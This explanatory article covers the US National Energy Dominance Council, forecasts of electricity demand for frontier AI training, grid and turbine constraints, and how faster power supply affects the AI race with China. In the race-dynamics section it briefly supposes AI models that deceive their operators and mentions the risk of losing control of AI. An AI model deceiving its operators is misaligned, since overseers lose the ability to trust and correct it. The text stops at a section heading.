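# The US National Energy Dominance Council and the AI safety debate over electricity and computing power

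## What the Council is and how it tries to get more power to AI

The National Energy Dominance Council is a White House body that coordinates US policy on increasing energy production. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 14 February 2025. Its members are cabinet secretaries and senior White House officials, and a small staff does the daily work, much of which concerns oil, gas, coal, nuclear power and mining. The Council comes up in discussions of AI because the largest models need a great deal of electricity, which the Trump administration considers necessary for staying ahead of China.

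An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and making and using one are both essentially arithmetic. Developers train a model by running data through it on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, and adjusting the numbers as they go. After training, the model needs more arithmetic on similar chips to produce each answer. People in the field call this computing power "compute". Each operation uses a tiny amount of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so the data centers that house the chips need power for cooling as well as computing.

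Data center operators are usually most concerned with how much power a site can draw at once. Engineers measure this in megawatts (a million watts) or gigawatts (a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor). A site also needs interconnection, which is the approval and construction required to connect it to the grid. New power plants go through a similar process before they can sell electricity, and a delay in either process can leave finished chips idle.

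### What the order set up

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), makes the Secretary of the Interior chair and the Secretary of Energy vice chair. Doug Burgum, a former governor of North Dakota, and Chris Wright, a former oilfield services executive, hold those posts. The Council has seventeen other members, including the secretaries of State, Defense and Commerce, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and the director of the White House science and technology office.

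The Council's role under the order is almost entirely advisory. It must advise the President on producing more energy and on improving permitting, generation, distribution and exports, and it must recommend a National Energy Dominance Strategy with long-range goals. Agencies must cooperate with its reasonable requests but keep their own legal powers, so the Council cannot issue a permit or order a power plant to stay open. Most of its leverage comes from its members, who can take such actions through their own departments. The order also gave the chair a standing seat on the National Security Council.

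The Council had other tasks to complete within 100 days, by late May 2025. It had to propose a national campaign to raise awareness of energy issues, review the most critical energy markets and suggest incentives for private investment. It also had to advise on what each agency could do under existing law to raise electricity capacity quickly, reopen closed power plants, approve gas pipelines and bring small nuclear reactors online.

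The order mentions AI once, in its opening statement of policy, which lists leading the world in AI, along with lowering inflation and creating manufacturing jobs, as a reason to expand energy production. The order gives the Council no task concerning the safety of AI systems and attaches no safety conditions to the power it is meant to add.

Trump and Burgum emphasized AI far more when they spoke. Trump told reporters at the signing that AI plants "need at least double the electricity we have right now", according to AFP's *Trump creates energy council to power AI race with China* (2025). Burgum called the situation an arms race with China and said, "The only way we win is with more electricity." That spring he argued that the United States led in technology but "China is winning on electricity", The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also floated a kind of insurance that would require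 a future administration to repay investors if it cancelled a fossil fuel or mining project. The House put a version in its 2025 budget bill, but the Senate did not pass that provision.

### How it speeds up projects

Richard Goldberg, who helped conceive of the Council and set it up, said that it works with companies to cut the time a project takes to get started from years to days (Cai and Lefebvre, 2025, *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council*). Other officials explained how it does this at an anniversary symposium in February 2026, transcribed in *The State of American Energy Dominance* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. A company brings the Council a stalled permit or a transmission problem, and the staff find the people in the agencies who can move it forward. Burgum said that a two-year environmental review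 is mostly waiting, with each office taking 30 days to answer the last. Without the waiting, he said, agencies had completed environmental assessments in 12 days and the fuller environmental impact statements in 24.

Those figures come from officials and measure only one stage of a project, since a power plant with a permit still needs turbines, a construction crew and a grid connection. The help is also selective. Burgum listed four priorities for the Council: critical minerals, power supply, oil and gas, and power and gas lines. Stevenson and Anchondo (2026) pointed out in *Trump’s ‘energy dominance’ council in search of projects to champion* that this list leaves out wind and solar.

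The Council also works abroad. Merav Ceren, its senior director for international energy policy, told the symposium that the Council had concentrated on AI and energy agreements with Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which Burgum signed. She said the administration's repeal of Biden-era AI rules was partly responsible for the agreements, and that the aim was to get other countries hooked on American AI technology.

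### From the AI Action Plan to the ratepayer pledge

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a policy statement whose second part covers infrastructure. The plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) recommends exempting routine data center work from environmental review, exploring a nationwide water permit for data centers, and opening federal land to them and their power plants. It says the government should first stabilize the electricity supply by preventing early plant closures and drawing on backup generators. The government should then optimize the existing grid through better lines and demand response, in which large users use less power when the grid is under strain. Finally, it should expand the grid, giving priority to "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn up when needed, and to newer technologies such as advanced geothermal and nuclear fusion.

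The energy part of the plan mentions the Council only as something Trump had already created, but the Council's staff work from the same scheme. Jarrod Agen, the Council's executive director, described his grid policy as stabilize, optimize and grow in an interview published as CSIS's *The National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), and Peter Lake, then its senior director for power, used the same words five months later. Neither man said whether the Council had written that part of the plan or adopted it afterwards. The plan assigned its research on understanding and controlling AI systems to other bodies, chiefly the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

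Trump signed an order on data center permits the same day. Under the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a "data center project" is one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, AI use, simulation or synthetic data. Qualifying projects can get faster reviews, federal sites and financial support such as loans or tax incentives. There are four ways to qualify:

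- the sponsor commits at least $500 million;
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The definition of a data center project already includes the 100-megawatt threshold, so any such project appears to qualify automatically. The $500 million route would then matter mostly for the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve data centers. The order does not name the Council, but it lets Burgum and Wright, as department heads, designate projects and identify federal sites. It also revoked a January 2025 Biden order on AI infrastructure.

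The Council was more clearly involved in what followed. In October 2025, Wright sent a directive to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, on letting data centers locate beside power plants and draw power directly from them. The commission responded with an order in December. Lake helped drive the White House proposals for connecting data centers quickly while protecting other customers from the cost, according to Siegel and Tamborrino (2026), in *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump’s Energy Dominance Council*.

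PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, which stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois. In January 2026 the Council's leaders, Burgum and Wright, joined the governors of all 13 PJM states in a statement of principles that asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new capacity by September 2026, limit price rises and make data centers bear their share of the cost. The statement was non-binding, as the law blog Gravel2Gavel noted, and PJM was pushing back on the demands the day they came out, according to E&E News' *White House, states plunge into power market politics*. The Interior Department's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) presented the statement as an agreement to advance more than $15 billion of power projects, with technology companies committed to paying, although it only requested an auction that might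 pay for plants not yet built.

In his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary national agreement on who pays to power data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to cover the grid upgrades the sites need. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether or not they used it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Without that last term, a utility that built for a data center that never opened would have to recover the money from its other customers.

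On 23 July 2026 Trump expanded the pledge to 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. These counts are from *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026) reported that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. Trump presented the pledge publicly and took credit for the idea, while the Council's known part was staff work, mainly by Lake.

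### Power delivered so far

Most of the power the administration counts as a success already existed. The Energy Department's *Unleashing the Golden Era of Energy Dominance and Lowering Prices* reports that more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity had been saved from closure by the end of 2025. The department itself kept five plants open, using emergency powers that belong to it, not the Council. Some of the other owners may have changed their plans simply because demand was rising. Lake also pointed to as much as 35 gigawatts of backup generators at data centers and similar sites, which the department made available during a severe winter storm in early 2026. He credited these measures with preventing major blackouts from a shortage of generation. They probably helped, but one storm is weak evidence, and emergency diesel generators are not suited to powering a new data center all year.

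New supply takes longer to arrive. Lake said that a team had prepared four executive orders on nuclear power in six weeks, and Trump signed them in May 2025. But Agen called nuclear power the long-term answer and expected oil and gas to fill the gap in the meantime. In February 2026, the Council's staff were still aiming for a new coal unit, which would be the first since 2013. Lake said that month that there was "a lot more work to do" before the country had enough power for the data centers it wanted.

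### Bills and the preference for fossil fuels

The consulting firm ICF estimated that rising electricity demand could increase monthly utility bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, the Associated Press reported. A year earlier, Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen argued in FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* that the Action Plan would raise bills and deepen reliance on natural gas. In the same article, Josh T. Smith of the Abundance Institute said the plan was right to make building easier and use the existing grid more efficiently, and that the environmental costs would probably be short-lived.

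Trump replies that bills will fall because data centers will build more generation than they need and feed the surplus into the grid. Burgum cites North Dakota as proof that demand need not raise prices. He said its electricity use grew by 38% and its prices are now the lowest in the country. But North Dakota has abundant coal and gas nearby, which makes it an awkward model for the mid-Atlantic. The pledge also deals with only part of the problem, because a company can pay for all the plants and power lines it needs and still bid up the price of gas and turbines for everyone else.

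The Council openly favours fossil fuels. Its founding order leaves wind and sunlight out of a long list of national energy assets. Agen defended this in the CSIS interview by saying that wind and solar had survived on tax subsidies and could not supply steady power. When a reporter asked why nuclear power, which also relies on tax breaks, deserved different treatment, he answered that it was new, under-funded and more American in its materials. Lake, who chaired the Texas utility regulator after the state's 2021 blackout, made the stronger case that Texas has about 75 gigawatts of wind and solar and still needs other plants when the wind drops at night. That is a good argument for building backup, but it does little to justify halting an offshore wind farm that was about 80% complete, as the administration did in August 2025 while calling the shortage of power an emergency.

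### Staff, strategy and the permitting bill

Some of the people who did this work have left the Council. Lake left at the end of July 2026, when the White House had not yet chosen a successor. Brittany Kelm, the senior adviser for oil and gas, left in August to run the Washington office of an oil company whose projects she had helped to advance, which raised questions about conflicts of interest (Stevenson, Bikales and Waldman, 2026, *A White House official helped an oil company advance its projects*). Burgum and Wright remained chair and vice chair that summer. Agen, who became executive director after the first one left in March 2025, still held the post in May 2026, according to a profile by Tiber Creek Group (2026).

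The Energy Department's *About NEDC* page lists the National Energy Dominance Strategy among the Council's duties but does not include the document. This lends some support to Elder (2026), who accuses the Council of operating in secrecy in a hostile magazine article from October, *Trump's Energy Council Is a Massive Sham*. Elder also notes that energy prices have risen by nearly 7% since Trump returned to office, faster than inflation.

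Much of what the Council has achieved rests on executive action, which a later president could reverse. Agen has said since 2025 that investors want rules that last 10 or 20 years, and he has pressed Congress for a permitting law to provide them. *White House energy director urges Congress to pass permit reform bill* (Carter, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the Senate had passed a permitting bill, and the House was due to vote that day on advancing it.

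## How much electricity frontier AI needs, and whether supply limits it

How much the Council's work matters for AI depends on how much power the largest models need and whether a shortage would hold them back. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a widely read estimate in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the cluster, or linked group of chips, that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 10 megawatts in 2022. He assumed that the power of the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, reaching 1 gigawatt in about 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. A 100-gigawatt cluster running all year would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States generates.

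Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply, ahead of chips. The grid had little spare capacity, long contracts tied up much of the rest, and a large nuclear plant takes a decade to build. He proposed using natural gas, and he blamed climate commitments and slow permitting for obstructing something he considered vital to national security.

He underestimated how many gas wells the 100-gigawatt cluster would need. He wrote that about 1,200 new wells in the shale around Pennsylvania could supply it. At his figure of 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, they would produce 12 billion cubic feet a day. He also wrote that the region's existing 36 billion cubic feet a day could run just under 150 gigawatts of ordinary generators, or 250 gigawatts of combined-cycle plants, which are more efficient because they reuse their exhaust heat. At those rates, the new wells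 would supply only 50 to 83 gigawatts. Supplying the full 100 would take roughly 1,440 to 2,400 wells, and his 40 extra drilling rigs would need 12 to 20 months to drill them instead of ten. If each well yields 20 billion cubic feet over its life, as he assumed, drillers would also have to replace about 18 wells a month, whereas he estimated two.

His argument still holds despite these errors, because the region had enough rigs as recently as 2019 to do the extra drilling. He correctly expected turbines to be harder to get than gas, but he thought companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years. By May 2026, the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on his forecasts.

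### From chips to gigawatts

Aschenbrenner assumed that the equivalent of one current chip would use one kilowatt in every year, so power in his table rises exactly as fast as computing capacity. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated a much lower power requirement because it allowed for reductions in power use.

Epoch began with Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 including cooling, networking and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. Training took about 4e25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations (a 4 followed by 25 zeros). If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would take 2e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much.

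Epoch expected power to grow far less than that. Chips would become four times as efficient, and a switch from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit numbers would double the work they did per watt. Training runs would also last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 megawatts is roughly 6 gigawatts. Longer runs lower the power needed at any one time by spreading the same work over more months, but they don't reduce the total energy used.

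Epoch then estimated how much power one developer could get by 2030. US data centers could grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 going to uses other than AI. If the largest developer held a third of the remaining 30 and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts. That is only a little more than the 6 it would need, and Epoch's full range was 2 to 45 gigawatts. The likely chip supply would allow a larger run of about 9e29 FLOP. Epoch concluded that power would probably limit training runs before chips did, but that runs of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would still be feasible by 2030.

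In August 2025 Epoch published a fuller forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

Recently, compute grew by a factor of about 4 a year, efficiency by 1.4 and run length by 1.26. With these figures, the formula gives power growth of about 2.3 times a year, close to the 2.2 the researchers measured directly.

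The researchers assumed that, through 2030, compute would grow 4.2 times a year, efficiency 1.33 to 1.52 times and run length 1.1 to 1.2 times. Power demand would then grow 2.9 times a year with the smaller savings, or 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.1), and 2.3 times with the larger ones, or 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.2). The researchers also allowed for uncertainty in compute growth and drew many random combinations of the three rates, which gave a range of 2.2 to 2.9 and a central estimate of 2.6. From about 100 megawatts in early 2025, power demand would reach 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

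The forecast is mostly above the historical trend because the researchers expected training runs to lengthen more slowly. Many runs already took around 100 days. A developer planning a run longer than 14 or 15 months would do better to start later, with better chips and methods, and finish at the same time.

The formula is weakest here. The forecast assumes that a developer that cannot lengthen its runs will build a bigger cluster, but the developer might instead settle for slower growth in compute. More efficient chips might also lead developers to do more training on the same power. EPRI acknowledges both problems, and also that the forecast leaves out limits on supply. Even so, the top of the forecast's range is less than a sixth of Aschenbrenner's 100 gigawatts.

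A single training run is only part of the demand, since several companies train large models and all of them also need chips to answer users' questions. Epoch AI considered more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States plausible by 2030, up from about 5 in 2025. *Powering Intelligence*, a separate EPRI analysis by Blanford and colleagues, projects that data centers of all kinds will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. In Virginia, where data centers are concentrated, it projects that they will use 39% to 57% of the state's electricity.

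### Whether the United States can supply it

By the end of 2025 Epoch AI had become more confident about supply. Its paper *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that US electricity output stayed flat for decades because Americans didn't want much more power, though people often cite the flat output as proof that the country can't build. Real electricity prices had barely moved in twenty years, and a persistent shortage should have pushed them up. Epoch then made the aggressive assumption that AI in the United States would need 100 gigawatts by 2030, and looked for ways to supply it.

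GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest gas turbine makers, plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. But US customers provide only about 20% to 40% of the big makers' revenue. If that share held, the whole country would get about 40 to 80 gigawatts, and grid planners would count on about 80% of that at peak demand. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a lower estimate of the big makers' output, around 100 gigawatts over five years. Gas could therefore meet most of the need only if AI companies outbid other buyers or paid for more factories, which Epoch thinks they would do.

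Solar power is quicker to expand. At the 2024 rate of 40 gigawatts a year, the country would add 200 gigawatts in five years. Epoch counts that as only about 40 gigawatts for data centers. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 to 29.8 gigawatts between December 2020 and September 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Over roughly the same period, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour, which suggests that Texas no longer lacks midday power. Batteries can move some of it into the evening. Solar is not on the Council's list of priorities, so federal policy is giving little help to one of the faster options.

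Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, such as during a summer heatwave, and much of that capacity sits unused the rest of the time. Data centers that cut their draw during peak hours, a practice called demand response, can use this spare capacity without requiring new power plants. Epoch cites an estimate that data centers could draw on 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if they cut their annual use by 0.25%, through partial cuts during about 85 hours. A 1% cut would raise the figure to 126 gigawatts.

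Google has agreed to do this in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried it at close to that scale. Epoch says the estimate may be too optimistic. Technology companies objected when PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, proposed making such cuts mandatory if too few data centers volunteered.

The price of electricity is unlikely to stop AI companies from buying it. In the newest AI data centers, chips cost about ten times as much as power, so a company could pay triple for electricity and still spend far more on chips. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI expected this gap to narrow, with power costing about 40% as much as chips by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more efficient. In December 2025, Epoch concluded that power shortages would add months to construction, not years.

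CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. The two positions are closer than they sound, because even the tightest constraint may cause a delay of only a few months. The severity of the constraint depends on how long a company has to wait for power and whether it can pay to avoid the wait.

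Expanding the grid and connecting to it take years. Epoch's 2024 analysis estimated that a new transmission line takes about ten years, that power plants wait an average of five years to connect, and that transformers take up to two years to arrive. Utilities take more than 55 months to process a request to connect a load of over 200 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025. Demand response helps less with these delays, because a site that agrees to cut its draw still needs a line and a transformer. EPRI similarly holds that the grid can support the growth but that timing is a major challenge.

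Companies are building their own power plants to open data centers sooner. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, estimated in December 2025 that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year. At that rate, opening a 400-megawatt site six months early is worth at least $2 billion, enough to cover the cost of many expensive turbines. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had installed more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its data centers.

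In October 2025 Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. But SemiAnalysis reported that in 2026 Microsoft signed deals for over 5 gigawatts of on-site generation, and Google, long reluctant to use on-site gas, planned 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines for a single campus. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest proposals from the first half of the year still called for fully off-grid power.

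This is good evidence for Epoch's view, at least for companies that can afford to build a power plant. But those companies then have to wait for turbines instead of a utility connection. Large turbines have six-year waits. Smaller ones arrive sooner but can cost over 50% more.

### Training one model at several sites

A developer that can't get several gigawatts of power at one site can split a training run across sites. Training adjusts the model after each batch of data. Data centers in different states can each process part of a batch, exchange their proposed adjustments and make the same update.

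Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt run of this kind using spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants, linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Processing each batch would take about five seconds, and exchanging data between sites would take less than a quarter of a second. Even if processing stopped during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch doubted that those particular plants would be available, but expected developers to find similar amounts of spare capacity nearby.

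Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers. Most companies still prefer one large campus, because a spread-out system is harder to operate, has more links that can fail and needs permits in many places. Splitting a frontier training run across sites wouldn't relieve a national shortage of generation, but it does mean that one utility's refusal to supply 5 gigawatts wouldn't stop the run.

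### What companies had built by late 2026

The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they all ran at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. To get this figure, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover cooling and other equipment. Actual use is lower, but the August 2025 forecast had assumed only 10 gigawatts worldwide for that year. Epoch AI's larger allowance for other equipment explains only a small part of the difference.

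Individual sites have grown roughly as the forecast implied. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year, according to a September 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page. This is near the bottom of the forecast range. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has therefore risen by about 40% a year, which matches the past improvement in leading chips.

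In November 2026 the largest site was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, not counting cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). So Aschenbrenner was right about 2026, but his later figures look much less likely because they require the capacity of the largest site to double about every seven months. At the current pace, the largest site would reach about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2028, compared with 10 in his table.

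Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, shows how working capacity can lag behind plans. Its seven US sites should total more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, and at least three will use on-site gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection. In April 2026 only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) first put its capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, then halved the figure after Oracle indicated that less was in operation. By November Abilene's computing equipment could draw about 0.82 gigawatts. With cooling and other equipment, that is probably close to the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the end of the year, so the delay was a matter of months. Other sites face obstacles that have little to do with power, including a local ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio.

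### Better methods and the demand for power

All these forecasts assume that developers will keep making training runs larger, because larger runs have produced better models. But developers also improve models through algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same performance from less compute.

EPRI cited an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that needs a 100-megawatt cluster today would need about 33 megawatts a year later, with the same chips and running time.

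The Chinese developer DeepSeek matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute, using around 3 megawatts. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. This began at about the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The largest training runs grew slowly for part of that period. EPRI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4e26 FLOP to train. In October, Epoch AI still ranked Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, as the largest run, at about 5e26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.2 times a year, it would have reached about 1e27 FLOP by then. Eight months is too short to establish a break in the trend, but the slow growth is some reason to doubt that progress depends as closely as it once did on the size of the largest run.

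Electricity still matters to AI. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, and developers run many experiments to find better methods. After DeepSeek's success, the large US cloud companies announced more spending on AI. A serious power shortage would therefore limit how many people could use the best models and how many experiments researchers could run. It would slow progress, though nobody can tell by how much from the size of the largest training run.

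This makes it much harder to predict from gigawatts of power when a new capability will arrive. A forecaster also needs to know how fast methods are improving and how developers divide their power between training, experiments and answering users. In 2025 Epoch AI described that split as roughly equal but could not say how it would change.

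## What faster power supply does to the AI race

A developer that gets electricity sooner can switch on its chips and finish its next model sooner. To save that time in Memphis, xAI rented gas generators whose electricity costs far more than a large power plant's, as CSIS noted. The effect on the AI race depends on who else gets power. If American developers get more power and Chinese developers gain nothing, the US lead grows. But faster permits and grid connections also help competing American companies, so the same policy can speed them all up without changing who is ahead among them.

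A hypothetical example shows why that matters for safety. Two American firms, A and B, are waiting for power to train similar models. A expects to finish in January 2029 and B in April. Researchers expect to have a reliable test for whether such models deceive their operators by the end of 2028, in time for both. If faster permits give each firm power six months earlier, A finishes in July 2028 and B in October. A is still three months ahead, but both firms finish before the test is expected to be ready.

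Suppose a Chinese competitor expects to finish in January 2030. The American lead over it has grown from 12 months to 18, and the American firms A and B could spend the extra six months waiting for the test. But if A waits alone, B overtakes it after three months. The larger lead over China makes AI safer only if the American firms agree to use it for safety or the government makes them. Writers on AI safety call this problem race dynamics, in which rivals move faster and take fewer precautions because they fear losing their place.

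### The case for building fast

Aschenbrenner cared as much about the clusters' location as their size. He argued in Situational Awareness that companies would build trillions of dollars' worth of them this decade, and that the only question was whether they would build them in America. He wanted them in the United States or a close democratic ally because they might train and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

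Aschenbrenner worried most about the Middle East, where governments were offering plentiful power. A host government could make it easier to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and pass them to China. It could also seize the data center and run the AI itself, or threaten to do so as leverage. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting AGI data centers abroad to storing finished nuclear weapons there. He therefore called gas power, or at least deregulation, a national security priority. He wanted environmental review exemptions and federal authority to override utility regulators.

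Aschenbrenner's argument is a good one for building clusters in the United States, because the government can guard and regulate a cluster in Pennsylvania more easily than one in the Gulf, however fast AI advances. The argument supports building at top speed only if developers would otherwise build abroad. If the Council's AI and energy agreement with the United Arab Emirates leads to frontier clusters there, the agreement will be hard to reconcile with this argument.

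Aschenbrenner has since invested in companies that could benefit from the shortage he described. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, reported about $5.5 billion in US stock holdings in early 2026, according to Goldman's *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (2026). Its largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. It also held CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and bitcoin miners whose sites already have large power supplies. He put almost all his own money into the fund, so he evidently believes his argument, but he now also has a financial interest in persuading others of it.

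Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for much of the same deregulation a year after his essay. Its *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and that a single frontier training run will need a 5-gigawatt data center that year. Construction could take up to two years, so developers would need their permits by 2026. Zoning, environmental reviews and approvals for power lines often take longer than that.

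Anthropic proposed that the government lease federal land to developers so they could avoid state and local zoning. It also proposed one broad environmental review of data centers, so that agencies wouldn't start from scratch with each one. The Energy Department could partner on new power lines to avoid lengthy state reviews, and the government could order a utility to connect a site if national security required it. Anthropic said the executive branch could do all this without new laws.

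According to the report, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year, while the United States added several dozen. But much of the training capacity the report recommends would serve competition among American companies. Anthropic expected a handful of them to need about 5 gigawatts each, or 20 to 25 in total, whereas a single national project would need only 5. Some of the urgency that the report attributes to China therefore comes from domestic competition.

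### Whether power decides the race with China

China's 400 gigawatts would matter more if it had the chips to use them. Epoch AI argues that China's AI chips are too few and not good enough to give it a computing advantage, even with unlimited power. American developers are more likely to have chips they can't yet power, so more electricity could widen the US lead, and China couldn't respond just by building power plants. But by the same argument, a few months' delay at American data centers is unlikely to give China the lead.

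*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that in 2024 the United States owned about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. But the American share was split among many companies, with Google holding about 15% of the world total and OpenAI 5% to 10%. If China put most of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10% of the world's computing power, against 15% to 20% for the leading American developer in 2026 and 2027, and America's fivefold advantage would shrink to between 1.5 and 2 times.

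A policy that gives every American developer more electricity could put more chips into use without changing each company's share of them, including the leading company's.

The AI Futures Project expects that energy will not be a major obstacle in 2027 and 2028, which it considers the crucial years. It thinks China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s, when China might make its own chips in large numbers and could use its energy advantage. The case for expanding the American electricity supply is therefore strongest for people who expect slower progress. But slower progress would also leave more time to build, which makes emergency measures harder to justify. The group considers enforcing chip export controls the most important step for anyone who wants America to win, though it would prefer that the two countries stop racing and agree on rules for developing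 AI.

If the US lead rests mainly on chips, the government may be able to impose safety rules without losing it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, accepting the idea of a race for the sake of discussion. He estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, worth one or two years of progress. He also estimates that a large developer might spend $25 million on the tests that current safety bills would require, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the cost closer to 1%, and he allows another 1% for the next round of laws. Together, these would reduce the US advantage from 10 times China's computing power to about 9.8 times.

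His percentage depends heavily on the guess about training costs, since $25 million would be 1% of a $2.5 billion run. But his conclusion would hold even if the percentage were much too low, because the advantage would still be more than eightfold if safety rules raised costs by 20%. By his account, chip exports matter far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed advanced chip sales. The weak point in his argument is time, because a rule that delayed every new model by a year could use up most of the lead he describes while barely raising the cost of training.

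Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building American companies' businesses in China, thinks the lead is much smaller. His Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. If he is right, a power delay of a few months matters more than Epoch AI's argument implies. But he also rejects the idea that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. He argues that the AI race has no finish line because competitors keep copying and improving on each other's work. For comparison, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

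Graylin says China is concentrating on putting cheap, adequate AI into factories, phones and public services while the United States pursues superintelligence. He compares this to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In his view, the United States is hunting the stag alone and may catch nothing. But he assumes that one country can't build superintelligence alone, which those who want to race dispute. They also believe that even a short lead would be decisive if AI began improving itself quickly. His evidence that models are easy to copy is a better reply to them. If he is right, the United States would still need electricity to run AI across its economy, but it would have less reason to rush several gigawatts to a single training site.

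Critics of the AI race can still support the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and takes the risk of human extinction seriously, judged the AI Action Plan much better than he had expected. He approved of its measures on evaluating models, understanding how they work and enforcing export controls. He also wanted more new power than it offered and criticised it for leaving out solar and wind. He objected that the plan treated AI as a contest for dominance and never mentioned the danger of losing control of it. He found the focus on dominance especially misguided in the section on international standards, since countries agree on common standards partly to avoid a race to the bottom.

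### A model of the race

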